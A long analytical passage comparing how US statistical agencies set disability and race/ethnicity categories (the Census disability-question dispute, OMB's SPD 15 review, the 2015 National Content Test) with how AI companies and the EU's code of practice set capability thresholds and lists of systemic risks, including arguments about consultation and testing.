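| Difficulty walking or climbing | 7.4% | 4.3% | 16.0% |

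The proposed measure lowered the overall rate from 13.9% to 8.1%, a relative drop of 42% that people on both sides of the dispute described as about 40%. In a population of some 333 million, the difference is about 19 million people. Counting people with "some difficulty" as well would have produced a rate more than double the old one.

The 40% drop came from changes in wording as well as the cut-off. The new hearing question, for instance, left out "deaf" and "serious" and asked about difficulty "even if using a hearing aid". But the two rates from the new questions, 8.1% and 31.7%, come from the same answers, so the gap of almost 24 points depends entirely on whether the Bureau counts people who answered "some difficulty".

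The cut-off also changes how groups compare. People over 65 are more than five times as likely as people aged 15 to 24 to be counted as disabled under the strict measure, and about three times as likely under the loose one. Difficulty walking is two and a half times as common as difficulty seeing under the strict measure, but the two are about equally common under the loose one. Charities for blind people and for wheelchair users could each find a cut-off that favoured their own case for funding.

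The cut-off can have just as large an effect on measured disadvantage. Suppose that 25% of people with a lot of difficulty have jobs, compared with 60% of people with only some difficulty and 70% of everyone else. With the field test's proportions, these invented rates give an employment gap between disabled and other people of 42 percentage points under the strict cut-off and 19 under the loose one. The same people have jobs in both cases, but the strict cut-off gives a wider gap because it leaves people with only some difficulty, who are more likely to be employed, out of the disabled group.

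The field test could not settle which cut-off was right because, according to Steinweg and colleagues, no official source gives a true disability rate to compare with. They had decided in advance to judge the questions by how consistently people answered when an interviewer called back and how often they left questions blank. On a simple count of changed answers, the strict cut-off generally did better than the old questions and the loose cut-off did worse. But a strict cut-off puts fewer people in the category, so fewer can drop out of it on a second interview. On an index that allows for this, the new questions were never significantly better than the old ones and were sometimes worse. An interagency committee decided that the new questions had passed, partly because earlier research had supported their validity. The Bureau treated the fall in the disability rate as information only and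 did not use it in the decision.

### The proposal and the response

The Bureau had good reasons for wanting a change. More than 90 countries had used the Washington Group questions in a census or survey, and the United Nations recommends them. By using the same questions and cut-off, American officials could compare how disabled people fared in the United States and in other countries. The four possible answers also give more information than a yes or no. Daniel Mont, who had chaired the Washington Group's analytical working group, argued that this detail could help advocates by showing that outcomes worsen as difficulties increase, according to WPR's *A controversial Census Bureau proposal could shrink the U.S. disability rate* (2023).

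The strict cut-off was defensible because the people it counted had more similar and more severe limitations than those who said "yes" to the old questions. Few people would want a disability rate that counted everyone who reported "some difficulty", a mixed group that included people with outdated glasses, people receiving disability benefits and, in one of Young's examples, someone expecting a full recovery from foot surgery.

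Still, the argument from finer detail supports the four answers but not the strict cut-off, because the Bureau could collect the same answers and set a different cut-off. For example, it could have required "some difficulty" in at least two areas. International comparison does need the common cut-off, but a secondary figure would be enough for that.

On 19 October 2023 the Bureau published its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of notices, as part of a package of changes to the survey. In the notice, the Bureau described the new questions as reflecting advances in measurement and did not mention that the disability rate would fall. Young showed the figures to a conference of statisticians six days later. The full report followed on 13 November, more than three weeks into a comment period that ended on 19 December.

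The most detailed objections came from another federal agency, the National Council on Disability, which advises the president and Congress. Its *NCD Letter to Census on proposed change to disability questions* (2023) complained that the public could not comment properly on a consequence that the notice left out. It said that a group of researchers, rather than the Bureau, had alerted disabled people. The Bureau had also withheld comments from public view until the comment period closed, so people could not learn from one another's submissions.

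Many critics objected that the Bureau had not consulted disabled people while it developed and tested the questions. Mont, who supported the proposal, said it was "probably a fair thing to say" that American advocates had come in only at the last minute. The Bureau confirmed to NPR that until 2023 the main committee had not included the Administration for Community Living, which houses the government's main disability research institute.

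The National Council on Disability argued that the cut-off conflicted with American law. Congress amended the Americans with Disabilities Act in 2008 so that an impairment can count as a disability without severely or significantly restricting someone. The law also disregards the benefit of medicines and devices other than ordinary glasses. A person who hears well with a hearing aid can therefore have a disability under the law and still truthfully report no difficulty to the Census Bureau. The council also quoted the Washington Group's account of its questions: "It was not our purpose to identify every person with a disability".

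The council's letter cites a study of people who had reported disabilities in another survey. The old six questions missed 20% of them, the Washington Group questions with the strict cut-off missed 43%, and a broader version missed 4.4%. This is strong evidence that the strict cut-off leaves out many people who consider themselves disabled. But the figures cover only the people each measure missed, and a measure that classified nearly everyone as disabled would miss very few. A second study in the letter found that the strict measure exaggerated how much more likely disabled people were to die than other people, much as the strict cut-off widened the employment gap in the invented example.

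Marlene Sallo, who directed the National Disability Rights Network and sat on the Bureau's outside advisory committee, asked whether the new definition would include her. She has a degenerative spinal condition and has "some difficulty" on some days, but she functions from day to day. Her committee recommended against the change.

### From the withdrawal to 2026

The Bureau received more than 12,000 comments on the whole package of survey changes, and most of them raised concerns about the disability questions. *Update on the Census Bureau’s Counting of People with Disabilities*, by DREDF, a disability rights organisation that opposed the change, says that some people used a template but that over 90% of the unique comments were also against the change. This percentage shows that the people most likely to use the figures had lost confidence in the plan, but it doesn't measure public opinion,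 because commenters choose to take part.

In early February 2024, Census Bureau director Robert Santos announced in *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* that the survey would keep the old questions for 2025. He promised more consultation and said he would recommend involving data users from the beginning of future revisions. The other changes in the package went ahead for approval. Michigan Public's *The Census Bureau is dropping a controversial proposal to change disability statistics* reported that three leading critics called the decision "a win for our community" but wanted work on better questions to continue.

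On 30 September 2024, officials met more than 100 disabled people, advocates and researchers. Santos then extended the pause to cover 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024). Scott Landes, one of the three critics, was still worried because the Bureau had not ruled out the Washington Group questions for later years, and the National Health Interview Survey already used them.

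Keeping the old questions also meant keeping a cut-off that almost nobody defended as ideal. *Comment on the Census Bureaus Proposal* (2023), a submission from Long COVID patients, cited an estimate that the six questions miss 40% of non-elderly adults whose symptoms significantly limit their daily activities. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), a study by an economist at the Social Security Administration, reports a larger gap. The questions don't cover impairments of major bodily functions, such as normal cell growth, although the law has since 2008. If the American Community Survey also counted anyone who had ever had cancer, diabetes, epilepsy or major depression, its 2023 disability rate for people aged 18 to 64 would rise from 11% to about 27%, or by 33 million people.

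Many of those people would presumably be surprised to be counted as disabled, especially if they had recovered years ago. The law protects them because an employer might still discriminate against them. That risk is a good reason to include them in a count of people with legal protection, but a poor reason to include them in an estimate of how many people need help at home. The study explicitly leaves open whether the survey should follow the law.

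The argument continued in 2026. In July, the National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026) called for better question design before the 2030 census, after a meeting of advocates and researchers. In October, ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026) carried an Associated Press report on plans to cut the National Health Interview Survey from 490 adult health questions to between 200 and 225. The questions proposed for removal included those about walking and the use of wheelchairs and hearing aids. Some researchers feared that the shorter survey would misclassify up to a quarter of wheelchair users as not disabled. Officials had not settled the final list and expected milder cuts than those proposed earlier.

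The pause did keep a real change in disability rates visible. In November 2026 the Census Bureau's *Differences in Old-Age Disability Rates by Education Level* (2026) reported that disability among older adults had declined in 2025. The field test suggests that if the Bureau had switched questions that year as planned, the new measure would have lowered the rate for people over 65 by more than a third, making the real decline very hard to see.

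### Capability thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies face a similar decision about how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most of them have based these thresholds on what a model can do, since nobody can directly observe how likely it is to cause a disaster.

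The policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in force in mid-2025 set slightly different thresholds for biological or chemical weapons. Under OpenAI's policy, a model had "High" capability if it could give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enabled them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic required stronger safeguards for a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Google DeepMind's threshold, which it revised that September, was "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" for someone with few resources.

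Like "serious" in the old disability questions, the words "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantial" in safety policies set a threshold without defining it. Millions of survey respondents interpret "serious" for themselves, and their differences partly average out, but a safety policy is interpreted by one company, which has an interest in releasing the model.

Suppose a company tests a new model on volunteers with basic scientific training. Graders score their written plans on two stages, making a dangerous substance and releasing it. Volunteers limited to 2021 tools score 20% on the first stage and 15% on the second. With the model, they score 60% and 18%. OpenAI's wording is about creating the threat, so tripling the first score looks like meaningful assistance, and the safeguards would apply. Anthropic's wording also requires deployment, so a company could argue that the model had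 hardly helped with the second stage and was still below the cut-off. The same result can therefore plausibly fall above one cut-off and below the other, although either company might read its own policy more cautiously and both would look at more than one test.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the wording. If volunteers using the best public tools of 2026 would score 50% on the first stage, the new model adds only 10 points instead of 40. A company that always compares its latest model with tools already available may never find a large increase, even if a series of small ones takes novices from 20% to 90%. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline, but the measured increase then includes some help that people could get without the newest model.

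Some laws set the cut-off by the amount of computation used to train a model, which is much easier to check than whether a model fits a verbal description. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the EU's threshold but below California's. However, the amount of training computation indicates little about whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

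Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that capability thresholds can contain an unstated decision about how much risk to tolerate. A simple formula makes that decision explicit. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a model is dangerous. Let *L* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards and *C* the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worthwhile when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

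If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should act when danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should act when the probability of danger reaches 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. Better tests can improve the estimate of *p*, but *L* and *C* depend on how much one values lives, useful research and the company's revenue. Most of the people who would bear *L* are outside the company, which bears much of *C*.

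Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend a margin of safety to allow for uncertain estimates, and they want outside parties to help set thresholds.

### Stating the use, showing the results, then choosing

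The disability dispute suggests that the body setting a cut-off should first state what the figure is for, then publish the results at several possible cut-offs, and choose one only after people have had time to respond.

Stating the use first would have shown that the Census Bureau wanted one number to serve several purposes. Monitoring discrimination requires a broad count that follows the law, planning personal care requires a narrower one, and comparing countries requires whatever cut-off the others use. An AI company also has several uses for a threshold. Protecting a model from theft can take months of preparation, so it makes sense to start preparing at a lower level of capability than would justify refusing customers' questions about biology.

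Publishing several results lets people see how each choice would affect them. The Census Bureau had these figures, including the 31.7%, but left them out of its notice requesting comments. Several rates could confuse the public and let campaigners pick the one they prefer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics handles this for unemployment by publishing six measures every month, from narrow to broad, and identifying one as the official rate. A finer breakdown of disability could expose individuals in small areas, so the Census Bureau would have to limit some local detail.

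AI companies need to change the last step. The Census Bureau earns nothing from a lower disability rate, but a company that chooses its cut-off after testing a new model can set it just above that model's score. The company could instead publish how its older models perform against several cut-offs, invite comment, and choose one before testing the new model. The US government could do something similar with its secret cyber benchmark by showing which past models would have reached each of several possible cut-offs, without revealing which one it chose.

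## Consulting the public and the experts

The Census Bureau invited comments on its disability questions only after it had designed and tested them, and it dropped the plan less than two months after the comment deadline. OMB, which was revising SPD 15 at the same time, began listening earlier and published its answers to the main arguments, so outsiders can check which comments changed the standard.

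### The review of SPD 15, 2022 to 2024

OMB announced the review in June 2022 and ran it in four phases (OMB, 2024). It first assembled the interagency working group of career staff, with members from 35 of the 38 agencies invited. The group had to advise on the minimum categories, the wording of the question, and what to do when people can't answer for themselves. People outside the government couldn't be members, so they could influence the group only by talking or writing to it.

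In the second phase the group drafted proposals and asked the public about them. It could build on an earlier group's review from 2014 to 2018 and a very large field test from 2015. It began holding listening sessions in September 2022, four months before it published anything. Organisations, academics and private individuals could each request a half-hour session, and the group scheduled 94 of them.

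OMB published the proposals in January 2023, along with questions on points the group had not settled. It allowed three months for comments and received more than 20,000. In March the chief statistician hosted three online town halls, where over 200 of the roughly 3,350 participants spoke. OMB consulted tribal leaders and members separately, since the federal government deals with tribes as governments.

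The group then did more research on some of the doubts people had raised and wrote its final recommendations. In the last phase, OMB made its decisions and published them in a notice in March 2024. For each main issue, OMB gave the original proposal, the arguments in the comments, the group's advice, and its own decision and the reasons for it. A commenter who opposed the combined question on race and ethnicity could find the objection in the notice and read why OMB had not accepted it.

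### What the comments changed

The two biggest proposals, the combined question and the Middle Eastern or North African category, did not change after the consultation. That alone doesn't make the consultation a sham, since most comments on the combined question and nearly all of those on the new category were supportive. When the public agrees with officials, the outcome can't show whether the officials were listening. Better evidence comes from the points on which many commenters wanted something OMB had not proposed.

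| Issue | What commenters asked for | What OMB decided |
|---|---|---|
| Central Asians | A mention in the definition of "Asian" | Agreed |
| Frequency of reviews | More frequent revision | A review every ten years, with public input |
| Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese | Inclusion in the Middle Eastern or North African category | Declined: most people from these groups had not chosen the category in the 2015 test |
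| Descendants of people enslaved in the United States | A category or question of their own, according to most comments on the subject | Declined until there is more research; civil rights groups were among the opponents |
| Order of the boxes | Alphabetical | No rule: a hurried reader might see "American" and tick "American Indian" by mistake |
| Race recorded by someone else | A ban, according to most comments on the subject | Still allowed, but agencies must use people's own answers wherever possible |

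Public commenters got what they asked for on a definition and on the timetable for future reviews. Most requests to change which people belong in which category failed, even when a majority of comments favoured them.

Federal agencies had more success with their requests. The working group had recommended that they produce plans within 12 months and comply within four years. After hearing from the agencies, OMB allowed 18 months and five years. The agencies also disliked the proposed list of detailed groups, such as Lebanese or Haitian, that every form would have to offer. In response, the working group recommended letting each agency choose its own. OMB restored a common list because it wanted comparable figures, but agencies can apply to use a different one. Their influence over the deadlines is reasonable because they know best how long it takes to replace a form, but it also meant that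 the bodies bound by the standard got the delay they wanted.

Some changes had little to do with anyone's comments. The final standard replaced the January proposal's box for Moroccans under the new category with one for Iraqis, because OMB switched to picking the largest groups in the 2020 census.

The most serious objection to the combined question was that Afro-Latinos, who are both Black and Latino, would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and disappear from the count of Black Americans. The working group reviewed the 2015 test, in which the number of Afro-Latinos did not differ significantly between the two formats. It then interviewed people who had ticked both boxes when they were recruited. About half ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" when shown the combined question. OMB kept the combined question and made the problem a priority for research.

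That decision is defensible, because a national test is a much better guide to totals than a set of interviews. But the interviews did show people behaving just as the commenters had predicted, and the group might never have looked for this behavior if no one had objected.

### Seven thousand postcards

Public pressure had a larger effect on the 1997 revision. That July, OMB's committee recommended keeping Native Hawaiians in the Asian or Pacific Islander category. OMB's decision in October reported about 300 letters on various subjects, about 500 copies of a form letter in favour of letting people report more than one race, and about 7,000 preprinted postcards about Native Hawaiians. Hawaii's congressional delegation also opposed the committee's recommendation.

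The postcard campaigners wanted Native Hawaiians to share a category with American Indians and Alaska Natives, as fellow indigenous peoples. American Indian tribal governments objected because they needed that category's figures for federal programmes that served their members. OMB then split the Asian or Pacific Islander category in two, which neither its committee nor the campaigners had proposed.

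It did so because it found one of the Native Hawaiians' arguments compelling. Native Hawaiians made up about 3% of the old category, so its averages barely reflected their circumstances. Suppose that 10% of Native Hawaiians were unemployed and 5% of everyone else in the category. The published rate would have been 5.15%, and an official looking for disadvantage would have seen none. Native Hawaiians make up about 60% of the new category. If 8% of the other Pacific Islanders in it were unemployed, the published rate would be 9.2%, which an official would notice.

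The campaign almost certainly caused the change, since the committee had reviewed the research and advised against moving Native Hawaiians. Nobody can separate the effect of the postcards from that of the congressional delegation. But OMB clearly did more than count postcards. They made up about nine in ten of the items it received, and it still rejected the remedy the senders asked for, while accepting the problem they described.

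The 1997 revision also helps explain why comments seemed to achieve so little in 2024. People had asked for a Middle Eastern category in the 1990s, but they could not agree on whether to define it by language or geography, so OMB deferred it for further research. The January 2023 proposal already contained the result of that earlier consultation. People who now want a category for descendants of the enslaved are in much the same position as the Middle Eastern campaigners were in 1997. They can take some encouragement from the addition of the Middle Eastern category in 2024, although it came 27 years later.

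### What comments are evidence of

A comment is good evidence of a harm or a gap that officials have overlooked. One Native Hawaiian explaining how the old category hid unemployment would have given OMB the same argument as seven thousand doing so. Comments can also reveal wording that people will misread. Many people told OMB that the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin confused them, and the census figures supported this.

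Public comments can't show what the population thinks because, as in the disability dispute, people choose whether to write. OMB received 20,000 comments, about six for every 100,000 Americans, and receiving more wouldn't have solved this problem. An official who wants to know how most people feel about a category has to survey a random sample.

Organised groups dominate public consultations because they read official notices and can give their members a text to send. OMB increased this advantage by using agencies' existing contact lists for some of its outreach, which would mainly reach people who already dealt with the government. Comments from organised groups still deserve consideration, and some deserve extra weight. When the National Congress of American Indians supported removing a reference to tribal affiliation from the definition of American Indian, its view was worth more than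 a stranger's. But officials should not treat the number of comments as a measure of public support. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A broadband industry campaign had generated millions of them, and one college student had submitted millions more on the other side.

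Experts miss things too. SPD 15's working group wanted the form to tell people they could report more than one group, to encourage them to do so. In a test run after the working group had finished, the added sentence made people less likely to choose several, and OMB removed it.

### How the EU chose its list of systemic risks

The European Union's code of practice is the closest parallel in AI to the SPD 15 review, because its drafters consulted widely on a list of categories and published successive versions. The list matters even though signing is voluntary because, as CSET explains, signing reduces a company's paperwork and legal risk.

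The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. According to their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office looked for expertise, independence (including no financial interests), and a mix of genders and countries. The 13 included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

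*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a European Policy Centre policy brief, reports that nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the code. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. After the opening consultation, the drafters collected written comments through a survey they sent to participants and observers, so a member of the public who first heard of the code from a news report about a draft had no comparable way to comment.

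Participants also had only two weeks to rate and discuss the first draft measure by measure, while OMB had allowed three months for proposals that were probably easier to follow. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the draft to 14 November 2024. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) closed at noon on 28 November, and the next round ran over Christmas.

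| Version | Time for comments | Risks that every signatory must assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Two weeks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Four weeks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
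| Third draft, March 2025 | Under three weeks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | None | The same four | Not one of the four; companies must look for other systemic risks themselves |

The drafters handled parts of the consultation well. In the first draft, they asked participants what should make a risk systemic, which risks were missing, and how to treat AI-generated sexual images of children. In the second, they published the tests they had used to choose risks, including whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether a model's developer could assess the risk, and whether anyone had already shown that such an assessment was possible. They also added notes on what had changed. In one, they wrote that a capability is not a risk in itself, which may be why they moved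 automated AI research from its own entry into the one on loss of oversight.

The third draft made it optional for companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Torchio and Goodgeri write that the second draft had already done so, but that draft lists such discrimination among the risks that companies commit to treating as systemic.

The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) complained in its comments on the first draft that the list favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harms to fundamental rights. Two drafts later, discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list, the opposite of what civil society groups had asked for.

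The case for removing it is based on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, a critical account in Tech Policy Press, says the drafters seem to have concluded that most human rights risks don't arise from such capabilities. A crude model can reject job applicants because of their race as easily as an advanced one. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems used in hiring.

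CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow and points out that the Act's own recital on systemic risk mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The recital is strong evidence of what the legislators intended, though it only guides interpretation. The second draft also gave a good practical reason for keeping discrimination on the list. Many companies build products on the same model, so a bias in the model can spread to all of those products. A regulator who inspected hiring tools built on that model one at a time could keep finding the same bias without tracing it back to the model.

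Another argument for the shorter list was that the code should, for convenience, follow safety frameworks that many companies already use. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) responds that only one of the frameworks cited in defence of this claim made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. If company policies determine what goes on an official list, the list will also omit whatever the companies left out.

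It is hard to tell how much company pressure contributed. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which the drafters openly listed as part of the process. Torchio and Goodgeri cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that called this access privileged. There was a sensible reason for the access, since developers know which tests are feasible. They could also refuse to sign, and several threatened to, which gave them leverage that children's charities lacked. Experts in the working groups said the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft. The timing doesn't prove that companies got discrimination removed, but the Commission's secrecy makes that suspicion hard to dispel.

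The final code drops the separate optional list. The other risks that companies must consider include major accidents and harm to mental health. Torchio and Goodgeri prefer this to the two tiers and consider the code an acceptable compromise, but they want discrimination added when the code is reviewed, by 2027 at the latest. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds only one reference to fundamental rights in the four named risks, a limited one under manipulation.

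### Comment periods at NIST

The US government also invites comments on AI testing, mainly on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft numbered SP 2400-801, covers how to evaluate uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as plan an attack. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, published the draft on 24 November 2026 and invites comments until 22 February 2027. That 90-day period is as long as the one OMB allowed for SPD 15 and more than six times as long as participants had to comment on the EU's first draft.

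The subject is a good choice for consultation because biologists who have trained novices, or statisticians who have run trials with volunteers, could improve such a test without seeing secret information.

Earlier in the year the centre had sought comments until 31 March on another draft, about automated benchmarks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A separate NIST team is accepting comments until 18 December on a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. According to NIST (2026), the taxonomy draws on published research, conversations with specialists and the agency's own work. Specialists therefore helped shape the categories before the 39-day public comment period began. This is probably the right order for technical terms, since few members of the public have a view on how to classify an attack on a language model.

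None of these invitations extends to the White House's unpublished framework or its secret threshold.

### The risks people hear about

Consulting the public on AI risks is also difficult because most people know about those risks from the news. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out reports of harm and sort them into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy.

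Socioeconomic and environmental harms received the most coverage overall, but Indian and Israeli outlets gave them a much smaller share of coverage than outlets in the other four countries. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, got little attention. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms.

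Allaham and colleagues measured news coverage, not public opinion, and their sample excludes articles behind paywalls. Even so, what people read probably affects what they worry about. An agency that asked Americans to name the worst AI risks might get different lists from conservatives and progressives. Neither list would reliably show which harms are most common, and both could omit a harm that journalists seldom cover. The agency would do better to ask people what has happened to them or to someone they know.

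### Whom to invite, when, and how to answer

A body setting AI categories should consult the companies that will have to use them, but it should keep their advice on feasibility separate from their views on which categories to include. OMB's agencies were good judges of how long compliance would take. A model developer can similarly advise that a test needs six months, but the time required doesn't affect whether the harm matters.

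People harmed by AI systems are harder to find than the people affected by SPD 15 were. Native Hawaiians knew they belonged to an affected group and had organisations to print postcards, but someone whose job application an AI system has wrongly rejected may never find out. Consumer helplines, employment lawyers and complaints staff see many such cases and could speak for people who don't know they were harmed. The body could also pay a random sample of adults to spend a weekend reviewing a draft, which would cost more than an online form but would include people who never read official notices.

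The timing of a consultation should depend on its purpose. Before anyone writes a draft, it is useful to ask which harms are missing, and the 2022 listening sessions were held early enough for that. Once there is a draft, people need to see its likely effects and have time to work through them. Three months seems about right for a list that will bind companies for years. The objection is that AI changes too fast for this, and the EU's drafters did have a legal deadline of 2 May 2025, though they missed it by ten weeks. Revising SPD 15 took 21 months from announcement to decision, and its ten-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI. Whoever sets the categories could add an urgent risk provisionally at once, and let the entry lapse after a year unless it survives a full consultation.

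The body should answer arguments one by one, as OMB did, and report form letters separately from individual ones. It should also publish at least a summary of what companies told it in private meetings, so that other participants can reply before the decision. When it rejects a request because there is too little evidence, it should say what evidence would change its decision. For example, at the code's next review, the EU's AI Office could state what a study would have to find about bias spreading from one model to many products for discrimination to return to the compulsory list.

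## Testing categories before adopting them

People who comment on a draft category are partly predicting how respondents will fill in a form, and a test can prove them wrong. Commenters wanted Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese to be included in the Middle Eastern or North African category, but the Census Bureau's 2015 test had already shown that most people in these groups would not tick that box.

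### Interviews, split samples and re-interviews

Statisticians usually start with cognitive interviews, in which people answer a draft question and then explain how they understood it. *Cognitive Interview Evaluation of a Combined Race and Ethnicity Question* (Willson and Schoua-Glusberg, 2024) reports on interviews that tested OMB's combined question with 150 people, 100 in English and 50 in Spanish. A man born in Iran ticked "Asian" out of habit and hadn't noticed the Middle Eastern box. A Black American was confused by the African countries listed under his own category, because his family's link to Africa lay too far back to trace. Interviews are good at finding such problems but can't show how common they are, because researchers choose participants for variety rather than at random.

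A split-sample test measures how much the version of a form affects people's answers. Researchers divide a random sample into groups by chance and give each group a different version, as the Census Bureau did with its disability questions. The groups are alike on average, so any large difference in their answers must come from the forms, but that doesn't mean either form is right.

To test a form's categories, researchers contact some of the same people again and ask in more detail. If someone ticked "White" on paper but describes herself on the phone as Lebanese and nothing else, the form probably missed information. The second answer isn't always more accurate, though, because people of mixed background may honestly describe themselves differently on different days.

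### The 2015 National Content Test

The Census Bureau used all three methods in 2015. It sent test forms to 1.2 million housing units across the United States and Puerto Rico and re-interviewed about 75,000 cases, according to OMB. Some households got the old separate questions on Hispanic origin and race, while others got a combined question with either blank lines or checkboxes for detail. Half of the forms had a Middle Eastern or North African box.

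The combined question improved most on the separate questions among Hispanic respondents, for whom the separate questions had worked worst. On paper forms, 27% of Hispanic respondents had skipped the separate race question. Bentley and Jones, who led the Bureau's research on the subject, reported that roughly 70% of Hispanic respondents to the combined question ticked only "Hispanic". Far fewer people were counted under "Some Other Race". In the re-interviews, Hispanic people's answers matched their original ones more often if they had used the combined question with checkboxes, while the format made little difference for most other groups.

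Checkboxes worked well except among American Indians and Alaska Natives, who gave less detail on paper when they had boxes to tick. This was probably because the boxes offered broad labels instead of the names of tribes. The Census Bureau now considers a blank line with examples better for them.

In the field test, forms that asked "Which categories describe you?" performed as well as those that mentioned race or ethnicity, so the test did not settle which wording to use. The Bureau had also tested the wording in interviews with 40 Spanish speakers, and it dropped the word "categories" because some of them took *categorías* to mean a ranking by social status.

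To decide who counted as Middle Eastern or North African for the test, the Bureau compared lists from 15 organisations and included the nationalities that more than half of them named. It also deliberately sampled extra people from 12 groups at the edge of the category, including Armenians, Somalis, Sudanese and Turks. Bentley and Jones gave these results for four groups:

| Group | Form without a Middle Eastern box | Form with one |
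|---|---|---|
| Iranian | About 80% under White | 85% under Middle Eastern or North African |
| Algerian | Over 96% under White | Over 80% under Middle Eastern or North African |
| Armenian | About 90% under White | About 70% under White |
| Somali | About 98% under Black | 94% under Black |

Most of the people the new box was meant for therefore chose it, and few Somalis did. The result for Armenians is convincing, although a substantial minority moved out of "White" when they had the choice. The Somali result is weaker evidence because the form listed "Somali" as an example under "Black", so respondents could see which box they were expected to choose. A fairer test would have left the example out. OMB at least accepted that all three groups needed more research.

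The feared drop in the count of Afro-Latinos did not appear, and the version with checkboxes recorded slightly more of them than the separate questions did. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023), a coalition that published a guide to the combined question, pointed to this result and noted that the Bureau had sampled extra households in Afro-Latino communities.

Willson and Schoua-Glusberg's team interviewed only six people with both Black and Hispanic backgrounds, and four of them ticked just "Hispanic". Two of the four identified most with the Hispanic culture they knew from home. The other two, both Spanish speakers, thought Americans were expected to pick one box. The Census Bureau's *OMB Race and Ethnicity Cognitive Testing* (2024) reports on a separate round of 100 interviews, in which most participants had no difficulty with the question.

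The field test and the six interviews can both be right. Suppose half of all Afro-Latinos leave out "Black" on the combined form, and half also left it out on the old form, by skipping the race question or writing in "Dominican". A split-sample test would then show no difference between the forms, even though both missed half the group.

The Afro-Latino Coalition's *Changes to Directive No. 15*, a comment on behalf of more than 40 organisations and 200 scholars, opposes the combined question. A fact sheet from the same campaign, Latino Is Not Race's *Inadequacies with the Testing of OMB Proposal for a Single Question*, calls the 2015 test inconclusive. The test's sample was nationally representative and people also answered online and by phone, so the fact sheet is wrong that the test left out the Northeast and relied on mailed forms. Its complaint about the age of the results is stronger,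 since they will be 15 years old by the 2030 census.

The two sides also want different things from the question. The Bureau considers it a success when a Latino ticks only "Hispanic", because re-interviews confirmed that many people prefer to identify this way. The campaigners consider the same answer to be missing race data, and with enough such answers, no one could tell whether Black Latinos fare worse than White ones. More testing can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides agree on what people tick.

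Even a well-tested question may go unused. The Census Bureau had planned to add the new question to the American Community Survey in 2027 but has since dropped the plan, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

### The gender identity question in England and Wales

The 2021 census of England and Wales included a new, voluntary question asking people aged 16 and over whether "the gender you identify with" was the same as their registered sex at birth. They could tick "Yes", or tick "No" and write in their gender identity. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census, had spent years developing the question. But its regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, concluded in its *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) that the question "did not work as intended".

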